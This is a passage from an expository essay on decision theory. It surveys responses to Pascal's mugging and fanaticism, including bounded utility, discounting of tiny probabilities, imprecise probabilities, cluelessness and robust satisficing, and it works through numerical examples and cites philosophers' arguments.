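Barrett would rather do without limits, but helps their defenders most when discussing Egypt. Fanatics can't consistently claim that background events never matter, because Russell showed that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson therefore proposes the weaker principle that a background should not change the ranking of two options if it is probabilistically independent of both. Once the donor learns the value of such a background, the two options are the same as before, except that the same amount has been added to every outcome. Wilkinson thinks comparisons should depend on differences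 in value, which this addition leaves unchanged.

The weaker principle avoids Russell's contradiction involving linked lotteries, and together with stochastic dominance it still implies fanaticism. But Wilkinson acknowledges that the two principles also imply almost every verdict of expected value theory. They rule out ordinary caution about moderate risks as well as the extreme caution that a limit on utility produces. Anyone who thinks some risk aversion is reasonable already has reason to reject one of them.

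Barrett objects that the weaker principle does not fit the reason for adopting it. If Egypt is irrelevant because nobody can change it, it should be irrelevant whether or not it is linked to the options. Such links are also likely in practice. For example, facts about human nature might affect both how well the Egyptians lived and how a present-day project will turn out. A fanatic who relies on the weaker principle could therefore still need to study ancient Egypt before choosing.

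Barrett's alternative is to judge each option by the difference it makes to what would have happened anyway. Barrett uses this idea to discount small probabilities, but one could also apply a limit to the difference. The threshold would then be 1/c whatever happened in Egypt or in distant galaxies. The cases of the lone person and the utopia would not be a problem either, because existing value would no longer count towards the limit. However, the donor would sometimes have to choose an option that is stochastically dominated once the background is included. Barrett is inclined to accept this drawback but recognises that others may not.

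A limit also prevents tiny chances of an infinite benefit from outweighing every finite one, which Beckstead and Thomas count in its favour despite their objections to it. A fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any sure finite benefit. By the definition of fanaticism, some finite prize at those odds is better than the sure benefit, and an infinite prize is better still. In Barrett's view, fanatics would in practice have to spend their lives pursuing minute differences in the probability of infinite value. With a limit of 1, a probability p of heaven is worth at most p, so Pascal's wager is subject to the same test as the mugger's promise.

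Barrett also concedes that some forms of bounded value ignore unaffected background events, and that bounded utility can avoid the money pumps that trouble fanatics. Barrett's remaining objection is that a limit reduces the value of large benefits, when the mugger's offer is suspect because of its one-in-10¹⁶ odds. A 90% chance of 10²⁷ happy lives would be an excellent prospect. Barrett would therefore leave the value of large benefits alone and give less weight to tiny probabilities.

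## The view that sufficiently small probabilities may be ignored

The simplest way to give less weight to tiny probabilities is to ignore them. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in February 1714, five months after he first described the game behind the St Petersburg paradox. In his original version, a player throws a die until it shows a six and wins 1, 2, 4, 8 or more coins, depending on how many throws that takes. The game's expected value is infinite, but Bernoulli thought that anyone who paid that much to play was sure to lose by it. He argued that a fair price is not always the expected value, because people should count very improbable cases as nothing, however large the prize. His letters appear in English in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

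Cramer's explanation, that huge sums are less useful than their size suggests, did not satisfy him. In 1728 Bernoulli replied that sensible people won't pay 20 coins for the coin-tossing version because they are almost certain to lose money. He then worked out what such a person must be ignoring. Cramer's game pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 coins and so on, so the chance of winning more than 20 is 1/64 + 1/128 + …, or 1/32. Someone who considers that impossible counts every probability up to 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin prize has a probability of exactly 1/32, so it drops out too, and the game is worth

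½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins

In a letter of 1732, Nicolaus Bernoulli counted the prizes in the St. Petersburg game up to and including 16 coins, which gave the game a value of 2½ coins. He admitted that nobody can find the exact limit, since there is hardly more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much money would make him rich, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

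Later writers based the limit on risks that people already disregard. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon put it at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 will die within the next day. (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translate his 1777 essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*.) The Marquis de Condorcet reasoned similarly and arrived at one in 144,768. An old actuarial treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, dismisses any such fraction as arbitrary, but says people might usefully work out which risks their own temperament lets them disregard.

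The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in a 2014 article. He argued that decisions, like other practical activities, do not require infinite precision, so in any decision there is some probability small enough to neglect. He did not set a single threshold for all decisions. Monton coined the term Nicolausian discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Under the definition quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, people should reduce small probabilities to zero and then maximise expected utility as usual. Monton's main reason is that people who don't do this can needlessly end up poor or close to death. He sets his own threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion and thinks other people may reasonably choose differently.

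With that threshold, Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet, because he put the odds that the mugger would deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. If he had guessed one in a quadrillion, he would have had to hand it over if the mugger promised enough.

Kosonen (2022) illustrates a worry like Monton's in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Every fifty years, Satan offers to flip a biased coin for Pascal. Heads will create an immense number of happy planets, and tails will put everyone on Earth in agony until the next offer. Over 20 million offers, the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Satan promises enough planets to make the expected value positive, so Pascal accepts every time, and the Earth almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Refusing every time would almost certainly work out better. People often defend maximising expected value on the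 grounds that it works out best in the long run, but here even a billion years is much too short for that.

### States, outcomes and tails

Suppose someone ignores every state of the world with a probability below Buffon's one in 10,000. A lottery with 20,000 tickets has 20,000 equally likely states, one for each winning ticket, so this person would have to ignore all of them. Defenders can avoid this problem with a relative threshold, ignoring only states that are, say, at least 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one. They can also ignore the least likely states until the ignored probabilities add up to some small total.

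Even with these repairs, the answer depends on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a drug has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a reaction that costs the patient 100 days in hospital, which is above Buffon's threshold. The reaction is equally likely to begin on any day of the week, so the probability for each day is only one in 14,000. A patient who lists the seven days separately can ignore the whole risk, even with the relative threshold. If the total probability ignored is capped at one in 10,000, the patient can still ignore one of the days. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that every rule for ignoring improbable states depends in this way on how one divides them up.

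Ignoring improbable outcomes instead of improbable states helps a little. If the patient loses exactly 100 days to any reaction, there is just one bad outcome, whatever day the reaction begins. But suppose the patient loses 97 days if it begins on Monday, 98 if it begins on Tuesday, and so on up to 103 on Sunday. There are now seven bad outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold, and the patient can ignore them all because of trivial differences between them.

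A more promising method is to cut off the tails. One ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores, for example, the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability. Since the ranking depends on how good the outcomes are, counting one reaction or seven makes almost no difference. The reaction has a probability of 0.05%, so 0.04% remains after the cut, and the expected loss falls from 0.05 days to about 0.04. Another version replaces everything in a tail with the outcome at the cut-off point, which leaves the expected loss at 0.05 days. In both versions, the mugger's promise lies entirely within the best 0.01% and no longer affects the decision.

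### Dominated choices

Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith's proposal in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). One problem is that people who neglect small probabilities can break dominance principles, which forbid choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose two insurance policies cost the same, but one also covers a one-in-a-million disaster. Someone who treats the disaster as impossible has no reason to take the better policy.

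Letting ignored possibilities break ties easily fixes that case, but problems also arise without ties. Suppose two free prize draws each have a 10% chance of paying nothing. Otherwise, draw A pays $50, while draw B pays one of 20,000 equally likely amounts between $100 and $300. B is never worse than A and is usually much better. But each of B's prizes has a probability of 0.0045%, so someone who ignores outcomes below 0.01% thinks B is worth nothing and chooses A. Cutting off the tails instead leads to the right choice here, and Tarsney sees no conflict between tail-cutting and dominance if the parts cut off can still break ties.

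Kosonen thinks money pumps are a harder problem. All versions of discounting conflict with Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, if you prefer one prospect to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second. A small game shows how this conflict can cost money.

Suppose a player ignores probabilities below 1%. The player tosses two coins and wins 5 dollars if both land heads, but nothing otherwise. After winning, the player may swap the 5 dollars for a 2% chance of 1,000 dollars. The player will swap at that point, because the 2% chance counts and is worth more than 5 dollars. Before the tosses, however, a plan to swap gives only a 0.5% chance of 1,000 dollars, which the player regards as worthless, while a plan to keep the money gives a 25% chance of 5 dollars. A player who knows they would swap will therefore pay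 ten cents in advance to remove the option. This leaves them with the same 25% chance of 5 dollars that they could have had for free by refusing the swap.

A player could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but fanatics need the same kind of resolute choice when facing Tarsney's coins, and it has the same weakness in both cases. The fanatic's money pump also requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas this one needs only two coins and a modest prize.

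Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a daily one in 20,000 chance of death will face about a 60% chance of dying from it over fifty years. One reply is to judge a whole policy rather than each occasion separately. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends wearing seatbelts as a commitment that reduces the driver's overall risk. The essay denies that seatbelts show people should make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. This reply is reasonable, but it requires deciding which choices belong to the same policy. One donor's gift may have a chance of making a difference that falls below the threshold, while the combined gifts of a million donors have a chance well above it.

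### When the probability is a guess

A threshold is fairly straightforward to apply to a lottery, because anyone can count the tickets. Suppose instead that a foundation has two models of how its research grant might prevent a catastrophe. It is 99% confident in a model that puts the chance of success at one in a trillion, and 1% confident in a model that puts it at one in 1,000. The foundation could compare the threshold with its best guess of one in a trillion, its credence-weighted average of about one in 100,000, or its upper limit of one in 1,000.

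| Threshold | Best guess: 1 in a trillion | Average: 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Count |

Using the best guess can be dangerous because it ignores the chance that the favoured model is wrong. If an engineer calculates that a dam has a one-in-a-trillion chance of collapsing, the main risk is that the calculation contains a mistake.

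The average includes that possibility, and it suits Monton's reasoning best because it reflects how sure the foundation is overall that the grant will achieve nothing. But almost all of the average comes from the model the foundation trusts least. If its credence in that model falls from 1% to 0.5%, the average drops to one in 200,000. That is below Condorcet's threshold, so a benefit that had counted in full would now be ignored, whereas an expected-value maximiser would only halve the estimate. A threshold can therefore make a decision more sensitive to invented numbers.

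Using the upper limit favors projects the foundation knows little about, even though it seems cautious, because the less the foundation knows about a project, the harder it is to rule out a high chance of success. The foundation would then ignore a well-understood one-in-a-million chance while fully considering a scheme that nobody has studied. Using a range of probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty, because the threshold may lie inside the range.

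### Small changes to middling probabilities

Many real long shots slightly change the probability of an outcome that is not itself improbable. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney gives the example of voting. A voter's preferred candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Funding to prevent a catastrophe is similar, since the catastrophe might or might not happen with or without the funding.

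In both of these cases, the safe bet adds 1 unit of expected value and the long shot adds 2:

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing good will happen otherwise | 1 unit for certain | A 2-in-a-million chance of a million units |
| A million units are about as likely as not | 1 extra unit whatever happens | The chance of a million units rises from 49.9999% to 50.0001% |

Someone who cuts off the best and worst 0.01% will choose the safe bet in the first row. In the second row, both possible results are much too likely to fall entirely within the tails, so the same person will choose the long shot, as an expected-value maximiser would. Tarsney thinks people who find the long shot fanatical in the first row will also find it fanatical in the second.

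One could answer that voters may ignore the tiny chance that their vote decides the election. This means judging options by the difference they make, as Barrett proposes. Tarsney objects that people should ultimately care about how well things turn out. Besides, if history is very sensitive to small events, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The chance of making a difference would then be too large to ignore.

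A limit on utility can fail in the same way. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, with a mediocre future at 0.5 and a splendid one just below 1. A safe bet would add 0.00001 to the utility of a mediocre future and almost nothing to that of a splendid one. A long shot would shift a one-in-a-million probability from the mediocre future to the splendid one, adding about 0.0000005 in expectation. If the future is otherwise certain to be mediocre, the safe bet is 20 times better. But if the splendid future is already 99% likely, the safe bet adds only about 0.0000001 in expectation, and the long shot is five times better.

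Ruling out all such choices requires a stronger principle, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism. It says that, for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, making the improvement whatever happens is always better than shifting that much probability from one outcome to another, however far apart the outcomes are in value. Quantile discounting is one rule that achieves this. One orders each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two prospects at each point, from the bottom 1% through the median to the top 1%. One then chooses a prospect that is better at almost every point, even if the other is vastly better in the small part that remains.

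### Improvements that lead in a circle

The trouble with always taking the likely improvement is easiest to see with a threshold far higher than anyone would propose. Suppose someone ignores any loss with a probability of one quarter or less. There are four equally likely states, and an option is worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units in them. A second option is worth 2, 3, 4 and 1. It is better by one unit in three states and worse by three units in the fourth, so this person switches to it. Three more switches of the same kind follow:

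1, 2, 3, 4 → 2, 3, 4, 1 → 3, 4, 1, 2 → 4, 1, 2, 3 → 1, 2, 3, 4

Each switch seemed to be an improvement, but the person is back where they started.

This circle catches only people who compare options state by state. All the options have the same chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, so someone using quantile discounting would see no difference between them. Tarsney constructs a sequence that catches this person too. With four states, it runs:

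5, 5, 5, 5 → 1, 6, 6, 6 → 2, 2, 7, 7 → 3, 3, 3, 8 → 4, 4, 4, 4

At each step, three states improve by one unit and the fourth gets worse by four. Over the whole sequence, every state gains three units and loses four, so the person has exchanged a certain 5 for a certain 4. With a threshold of one in a million, the same construction needs a million states and a million steps, but it ends the same way.

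The argument needs only three premises besides General Anti-Fanaticism. The first is that for every outcome there is a better one. Value could still have an upper limit, because the improvements can get smaller and smaller. Anyone who rejects this premise has to believe that some possible world could not be improved at all, even by making one person slightly happier. Leibniz believed this about the actual world. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters might believe it about any world without suffering.

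Another premise, Minimal Dominance, is that a person should prefer the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one. One could reject this by treating all sufficiently good outcomes as equal when making decisions. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long and happy lives might have the same maximum utility. A person would then have no preference between the certainty of one trillion such lives and the certainty of two trillion, while admitting that two trillion would be better. Tarsney finds this implausible, although an ordinary limit on utility already gives the second trillion very little weight, and this view only reduces that weight to zero.

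The remaining premise is Acyclicity, the requirement that preferences never run in a circle. Tarsney considers it the easiest of the three to give up. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could exploit them in practice. But circular preferences can also leave a person with no acceptable choice. If all five options in the four-state sequence are available at once, the person prefers some other option to each of them.

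Tarsney compares the argument to one by the philosopher Derek Parfit against people who would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of people an extra minute. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, and a different person could receive the year each time. Everyone gains one year if they always choose the year, but nearly two if they always choose the minute. Parfit's opponents can reply that in other cases tiny benefits, such as licks of a lollipop, never add up to a great one, such as a close friendship. People who ignore small probabilities can't reply this way, because enough probability shifts of one in a million add up to certainty.

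Tarsney therefore rejects General Anti-Fanaticism, but this doesn't establish fanaticism. If people must also be able to rank every pair of prospects, and do so transitively, the argument yields only the much weaker conclusion that for any sure improvement and any probability above zero, there is at least one case in which shifting that much probability, or less, is better than making the improvement. Someone with bounded utility accepts this and can still refuse a mugger who is unlikely enough to deliver.

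## The view that unknown probabilities should not become single numbers

Applying a threshold for small probabilities, like calculating an expected value, requires a probability. The foundation with two conflicting models had to choose between its best guess, its average and its upper limit before it could apply a threshold. Some philosophers and economists think it should not have to choose, because weak evidence supports only a range of probabilities. In their view, anyone who picks one number from that range is pretending to know more than they do.

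The classic case is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version that Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses, a player makes two choices, and a winning bet always pays $100:

| | Known chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) |
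| Second choice | Black or yellow (60 balls) | Red or yellow (30 to 90 balls) |

Many people take the known chance both times, so they can't be maximising expected value with a single probability for each colour. To prefer red to black, they would have to expect fewer than 30 black balls, but to prefer black or yellow to red or yellow, they would have to expect more than 30.

This doesn't prove that a range is the right response to weak evidence, since people may be choosing badly. The urn is also an easy case for defenders of single numbers, who can expect 30 black and 30 yellow balls because nothing distinguishes the two colors. A foundation guessing at the chance that its grant prevents a catastrophe has no similar symmetry to base a number on.

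### Four rules for a range

Suppose P is the set of all probability assignments that a person's evidence leaves open. For Ellsberg's urn, every assignment in P gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set. Models like this have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). These models make choosing harder because an option A has a separate expected utility, Eₚ(A), for each assignment p in P. Below, min and max stand for the lowest and highest of these values, or the limits they approach.

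1. **Worst case.** Choose the option with the highest value of min Eₚ(A).
2. **Weighted cases.** Choose the option with the highest value of α × min Eₚ(A) + (1 − α) × max Eₚ(A), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism.
3. **E-admissibility.** Option A is permissible if, for some p in P, Eₚ(A) ≥ Eₚ(B) for every other option B.
4. **Maximality.** Option A is permissible unless there is some other option B for which Eₚ(B) > Eₚ(A) for every p in P.

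In *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva defines the worst-case rule, E-admissibility, maximality and an optimistic rule that considers only the best case. The weighted rule is a compromise between the optimistic and worst-case rules.

In Ellsberg's first choice, the bet on red is worth $33.33, while the bet on black is worth between $0 and $66.67. The worst-case rule favours red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, which matches what many people choose. The weighted rule gives the same answers if α is above one half. E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet in both choices.

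E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. For example, someone might be offered a choice between $10 if a coin of completely unknown bias lands heads, $10 if it lands tails, and $4 for certain. Whatever the bias, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least $5, so the $4 is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. But the $4 is better than either bet when that bet has less than a 40% chance of winning. Neither bet is better than the $4 for every possible bias, so maximality permits taking the $4.

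### A promise and a threat

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who doesn't want to name a single probability. When the mugger presses him, he offers a range between just above zero and 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Suppose the mugger again promises 10¹⁸ happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected net result from handing it over then ranges from a loss of almost one day to a gain of 99.

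Under the worst-case rule, Pascal keeps his wallet. Under the weighted rule, paying is worth

α × (−1) + (1 − α) × 99 = 99 − 100α

so he pays unless α is at least 0.99. If the mugger promises a hundred times as much, α has to be at least 0.9999. However pessimistic Pascal is, as long as he gives the best case some weight, a large enough promise will persuade him.

E-admissibility and maximality allow Pascal to pay or refuse. Paying is better if the mugger's promise has a probability above one in 10¹⁸, refusing is better if the probability is lower, and his range includes probabilities on both sides. As long as the range has no minimum above zero, a bigger promise never makes payment obligatory, because the range still extends below the new break-even point. Hiller and Hasan's mugger demands that Pascal name such a minimum, on the grounds that anything possible should have a probability above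 zero. Pascal can accept that principle and still refuse to name a minimum, since every number in his range is above zero. If he did name one, say one in 10³⁰, all four rules would require him to pay once the mugger promised more than 10³⁰ days.

An infinite prize removes the protection that a range of probabilities can offer. Neiva shows that if someone's range of probabilities for God's existence excludes zero, wagering on God has infinite expected utility at every point in the range, and all the decision rules Neiva considers require wagering. Neiva also argues that a rational person's range may not include zero.

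Suppose the stranger makes a threat, as in Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle that Bostrom turned into a dialogue. Pascal must hand over his wallet or suffer 10¹⁸ days of misery, and the probability that the stranger can do this has the same range as before. Assume that paying would certainly remove the danger, and that a day of misery is as bad as a happy day is good. If Pascal refuses, his expected loss is anywhere from almost nothing to 100 days, while if he pays, he loses one day.

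| Rule | Promise of 10¹⁸ happy days | Threat of 10¹⁸ days of misery |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Pay |
| Weighted cases | Pay if α is below 0.99 | Pay if α is above 0.01 |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

The worst-case rule protects Pascal from promises but not from threats. When threatened, he acts exactly like an expected-value maximiser who is sure that the probability is one in 10 quadrillion. If the stranger threatened him with 10³⁰ days, he would give up as much as 10¹⁴ happy days (about 270 billion years) to avoid a danger that almost certainly doesn't exist. A funder who follows this rule would turn down speculative benefits but could still be fanatical about speculative disasters, spending everything on preventing them.

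### Whether remote harms and benefits cancel

Hiller and Hasan save Pascal by adapting the many-gods objection to his wager instead of relying on these rules. The objection is that other gods might reward the opposite choice. In their dialogue, a second stranger asks what might happen if Pascal refuses to pay. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote reward for paying, but there are just as many remote rewards for refusing. If each reward on one side is matched by an equally large and equally likely reward on the other, he can ignore them all and think only about the wallet.

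They add that anyone able to grant unlimited bliss would hardly need Pascal's money, so the mugger's request is evidence against the mugger's powers. But they don't think people may ignore every small probability. A drive in a petrol car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, and the difference between those chances counts.

Yudkowsky warned that, for an expected-value maximiser, the rewards for paying and for refusing cancel out only if their probabilities are very close. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, Pascal should keep his wallet only if the first probability exceeds the second by less than one in 10¹⁸. If the first is one in 10¹⁶, the second must be at least 99% as large. With the same first probability but 10³⁰ days at stake, the two must agree to within one part in 10¹⁴. No observation could establish that, so Pascal needs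 a principled reason to treat them as equal.

The worst-case rule also depends on a close match between opposing risks. Suppose Pascal also considers a being who would inflict 10¹⁸ days of misery on him for giving in to the threat. If this risk has the same range of probabilities as the threat, the worst case is an expected loss of 101 days if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so he should refuse. But if the upper end of its range is more than 1% lower than the threat's, he should pay.

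In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains when it is reasonable to treat opposite possibilities as equally likely. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when other people meet, and so which children they later have. One of these children's descendants might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is a precisely similar story in which walking past does. Greaves thinks the two stories clearly deserve equal credence, so these remote effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping her and walking past.

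The actual effects are still unlikely to cancel. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. Helping the old lady will probably be much better or much worse than walking past, but nobody has any reason to expect one rather than the other.

The philosopher James Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without some restriction, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this objection refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors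 and scientists rely on versions of it whenever they analyse a trial from a neutral prior. Nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but two stories that differ only in which action begins them are very good candidates for equal probabilities.

### When the reasons do not match

Greaves contrasts the case of the old lady with cases of what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are some reasons to think that one action's hard-to-foresee effects will tend to be substantially better, some reasons to think the other's will be, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

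Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many more children parents decide to have, and people disagree about whether the population is already too large or too small. Foreign charity might also make citizens less likely to demand proper health services from their government. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to assume that they cancel out.

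Using ranges instead of single numbers can change the conclusion even when the possible benefits and harms seem to cancel. Suppose a foundation's grant has between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people, and a chance in the same range of causing one. The expected benefit and the expected harm could each be anything from 10 to 10,000 lives, so the net result could be anything from −9,990 to 9,990. If the two chances were exactly equal, the net result would be zero, and saving one additional life for certain would be enough to justify the grant. With the ranges, that extra life only moves the ends to −9,989 and 9,991. Under maximality, the foundation may still either make the grant or decline it.

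Mogensen uses this reasoning to argue that a donor who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The choice looks easy because Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

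The argument depends on how much a tiny change in the risk of human extinction is worth. Mogensen cites a conservative calculation by Bostrom in which reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change of one in 10¹⁶, the same odds Pascal gave the mugger, is worth at least one life. Nobody can estimate the effect of mosquito nets on human survival that precisely. If the donor's set includes even one probability assignment under which funding nets makes extinction slightly more likely than funding wishes does, Make-A-Wish can have the higher expected value under that assignment. Maximality then permits either donation.

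Adding more options might change the answer. If the worry is that nets lead to overpopulation, a family-planning charity would probably do better than Make-A-Wish. Perhaps every probability assignment that counts against the nets favours some such alternative. Make-A-Wish would then never be the best option, and E-admissibility would forbid it. Maximality would still permit it unless one alternative was better on every assignment in the range. But Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist, since other charities have uncertain side effects too.

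Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is correct, and is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. The argument that the range must be wide enough to include both answers also rests largely on intuition. But if the argument holds for mosquito nets, it should apply at least as strongly to most projects with speculative benefits, which have less evidence behind them. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that people trying to do good in the near term can reduce the problem, whereas serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker if nobody knows whether the long-term future will be good or bad.

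### Consequences nobody has thought of

All these ranges cover possibilities that someone has described. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safer replacement for the toxic and flammable gases in refrigerators. A careful funder could have weighed the chances of leaks, fires and poisoning, but not of damage to the ozone layer, which scientists first linked to these chemicals in 1974. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance unawareness.

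DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness leaves people who want to benefit everyone impartially with no justified preference between any two actions. The argument has three steps:

1. To prefer one action on these grounds, a person needs reason to think that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
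3. When the consequences include everything that will ever happen to anyone, everyone's understanding is that coarse.

An expected value calculation could include an extra outcome, "something nobody has thought of", with its own probability and value. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5% chance that something unforeseen determines the result instead. If the unforeseen result could be anything from a million deaths to a million lives saved, the project's expected value could be anything from −49,050 to 50,950 lives. Whether the project looks good or bad then depends on the guess about the unforeseen result, and DiGiovanni thinks any precise guess would be arbitrary.

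Others answer that unknown benefits and unknown harms should cancel, since nobody knows which are larger. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consequence should change people's beliefs about those still undiscovered, which would break the symmetry. That reply isn't decisive, because an estimate of zero could be reasonable before the discovery and a different one reasonable afterwards. A better reason to doubt that the unknown effects cancel is that past discoveries already provide some evidence about them, and this evidence points in both directions, as it does with the nets.

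Critics also worry that the argument proves too much. People choose jobs and houses without foreseeing everything that might follow, and nobody concludes that all their choices are baseless. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how everyday choices work and have a record of success with them, but have neither for effects on the whole future. This makes the third step the easiest to doubt, since it depends on how much worse people's judgement gets as the scale increases, and DiGiovanni admits that intuitions about this differ.

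The dispute is still going on. In June, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument, with $7,000 in regular prizes and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. One entry, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), uses simulations to examine whether agents who act on best guesses do better than agents who treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni's general reply to such arguments is that one can't measure who does better without first deciding how to weigh the possible outcomes. Simulations can show which policies work in the worlds a programmer specifies, but people who are unaware of important possibilities do not know which worlds to specify.

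### Robust satisficing

Planners who face deep uncertainty often use a more practical rule called robust satisficing. They choose an option that does well enough across a wide range of possible futures, even if another option would do far better in one of them. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether the rule is sound for rational choice as well as useful for planning.

Suppose a foundation wants to save at least 100 lives and has four models of what its money would achieve:

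| Lives saved | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 120 | 110 | 105 | 60 |
| Speculative research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 million |

The clinics reach the target in three models and the research in only one, so the foundation builds clinics. It doesn't need to know how likely Model 4 is, or whether the research would save 10 million people or 10 billion. Pascal can use the same rule. If his target is to keep his wallet and have an ordinary week, refusing achieves that in nearly every future he can describe, whether the stranger makes a promise or a threat.

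Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that the rule implicitly depends on probabilities. Counting models makes sense only if each deserves similar weight. If the foundation splits Model 4 into ten slightly different variants, the research reaches the target in ten of the 13 models, and the clinics reach it in only three. To avoid this, the foundation has to say that the ten variants together matter no more than Model 1, which is very close to giving them a probability. Likewise, when Pascal counts the futures with real magicians as few, he is in effect ignoring a small probability.

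They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best option that is also robust. The choice of target makes a large difference. If the foundation aimed to save 10,000 lives, only the research could succeed. A government planning a city's water supply can base its target on what the city needs, but a donor who wants to do as much good as possible has no obvious target.

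Responding to Thorstad and Mogensen's earlier paper on heuristics for clueless agents, DiGiovanni argues that a rule of thumb gives impartial altruists a reason to act only if they have grounds to think following it leads to better consequences overall. If the foundation's target includes every effect until the end of time, nobody can tell whether the clinics meet it. If the target covers only the next 20 years, the rule gives clear advice, but only because the foundation has left out the effects that made the choice difficult.

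### Bets that guarantee a profit

Adam Elga raised a well-known objection to ranges in 2010. Mogensen describes someone who will be offered two bets in quick succession about the same uncertain claim:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose the person's probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 90%. Bet A has a negative expected value if the probability is above 60%, and bet B has one if the probability is below 40%. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the person is therefore permitted to decline bet A and then bet B, even though they knew from the start that taking both would guarantee $5.

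One reply is that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible. Someone who has declined bet A would then have a reason to accept bet B. This makes the right choice depend on past decisions, as resolute choice does for fanatics and for people who ignore small probabilities. DiGiovanni finds this easier to accept than an arbitrary comparison between options. The person can also avoid the loss, since the rules permit them to accept both bets.

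The worst-case rule handles Elga's bets better. A person who follows it and thinks ahead knows that after accepting bet A they will accept bet B to secure the $5, so they accept both. But as Mogensen notes, the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information.

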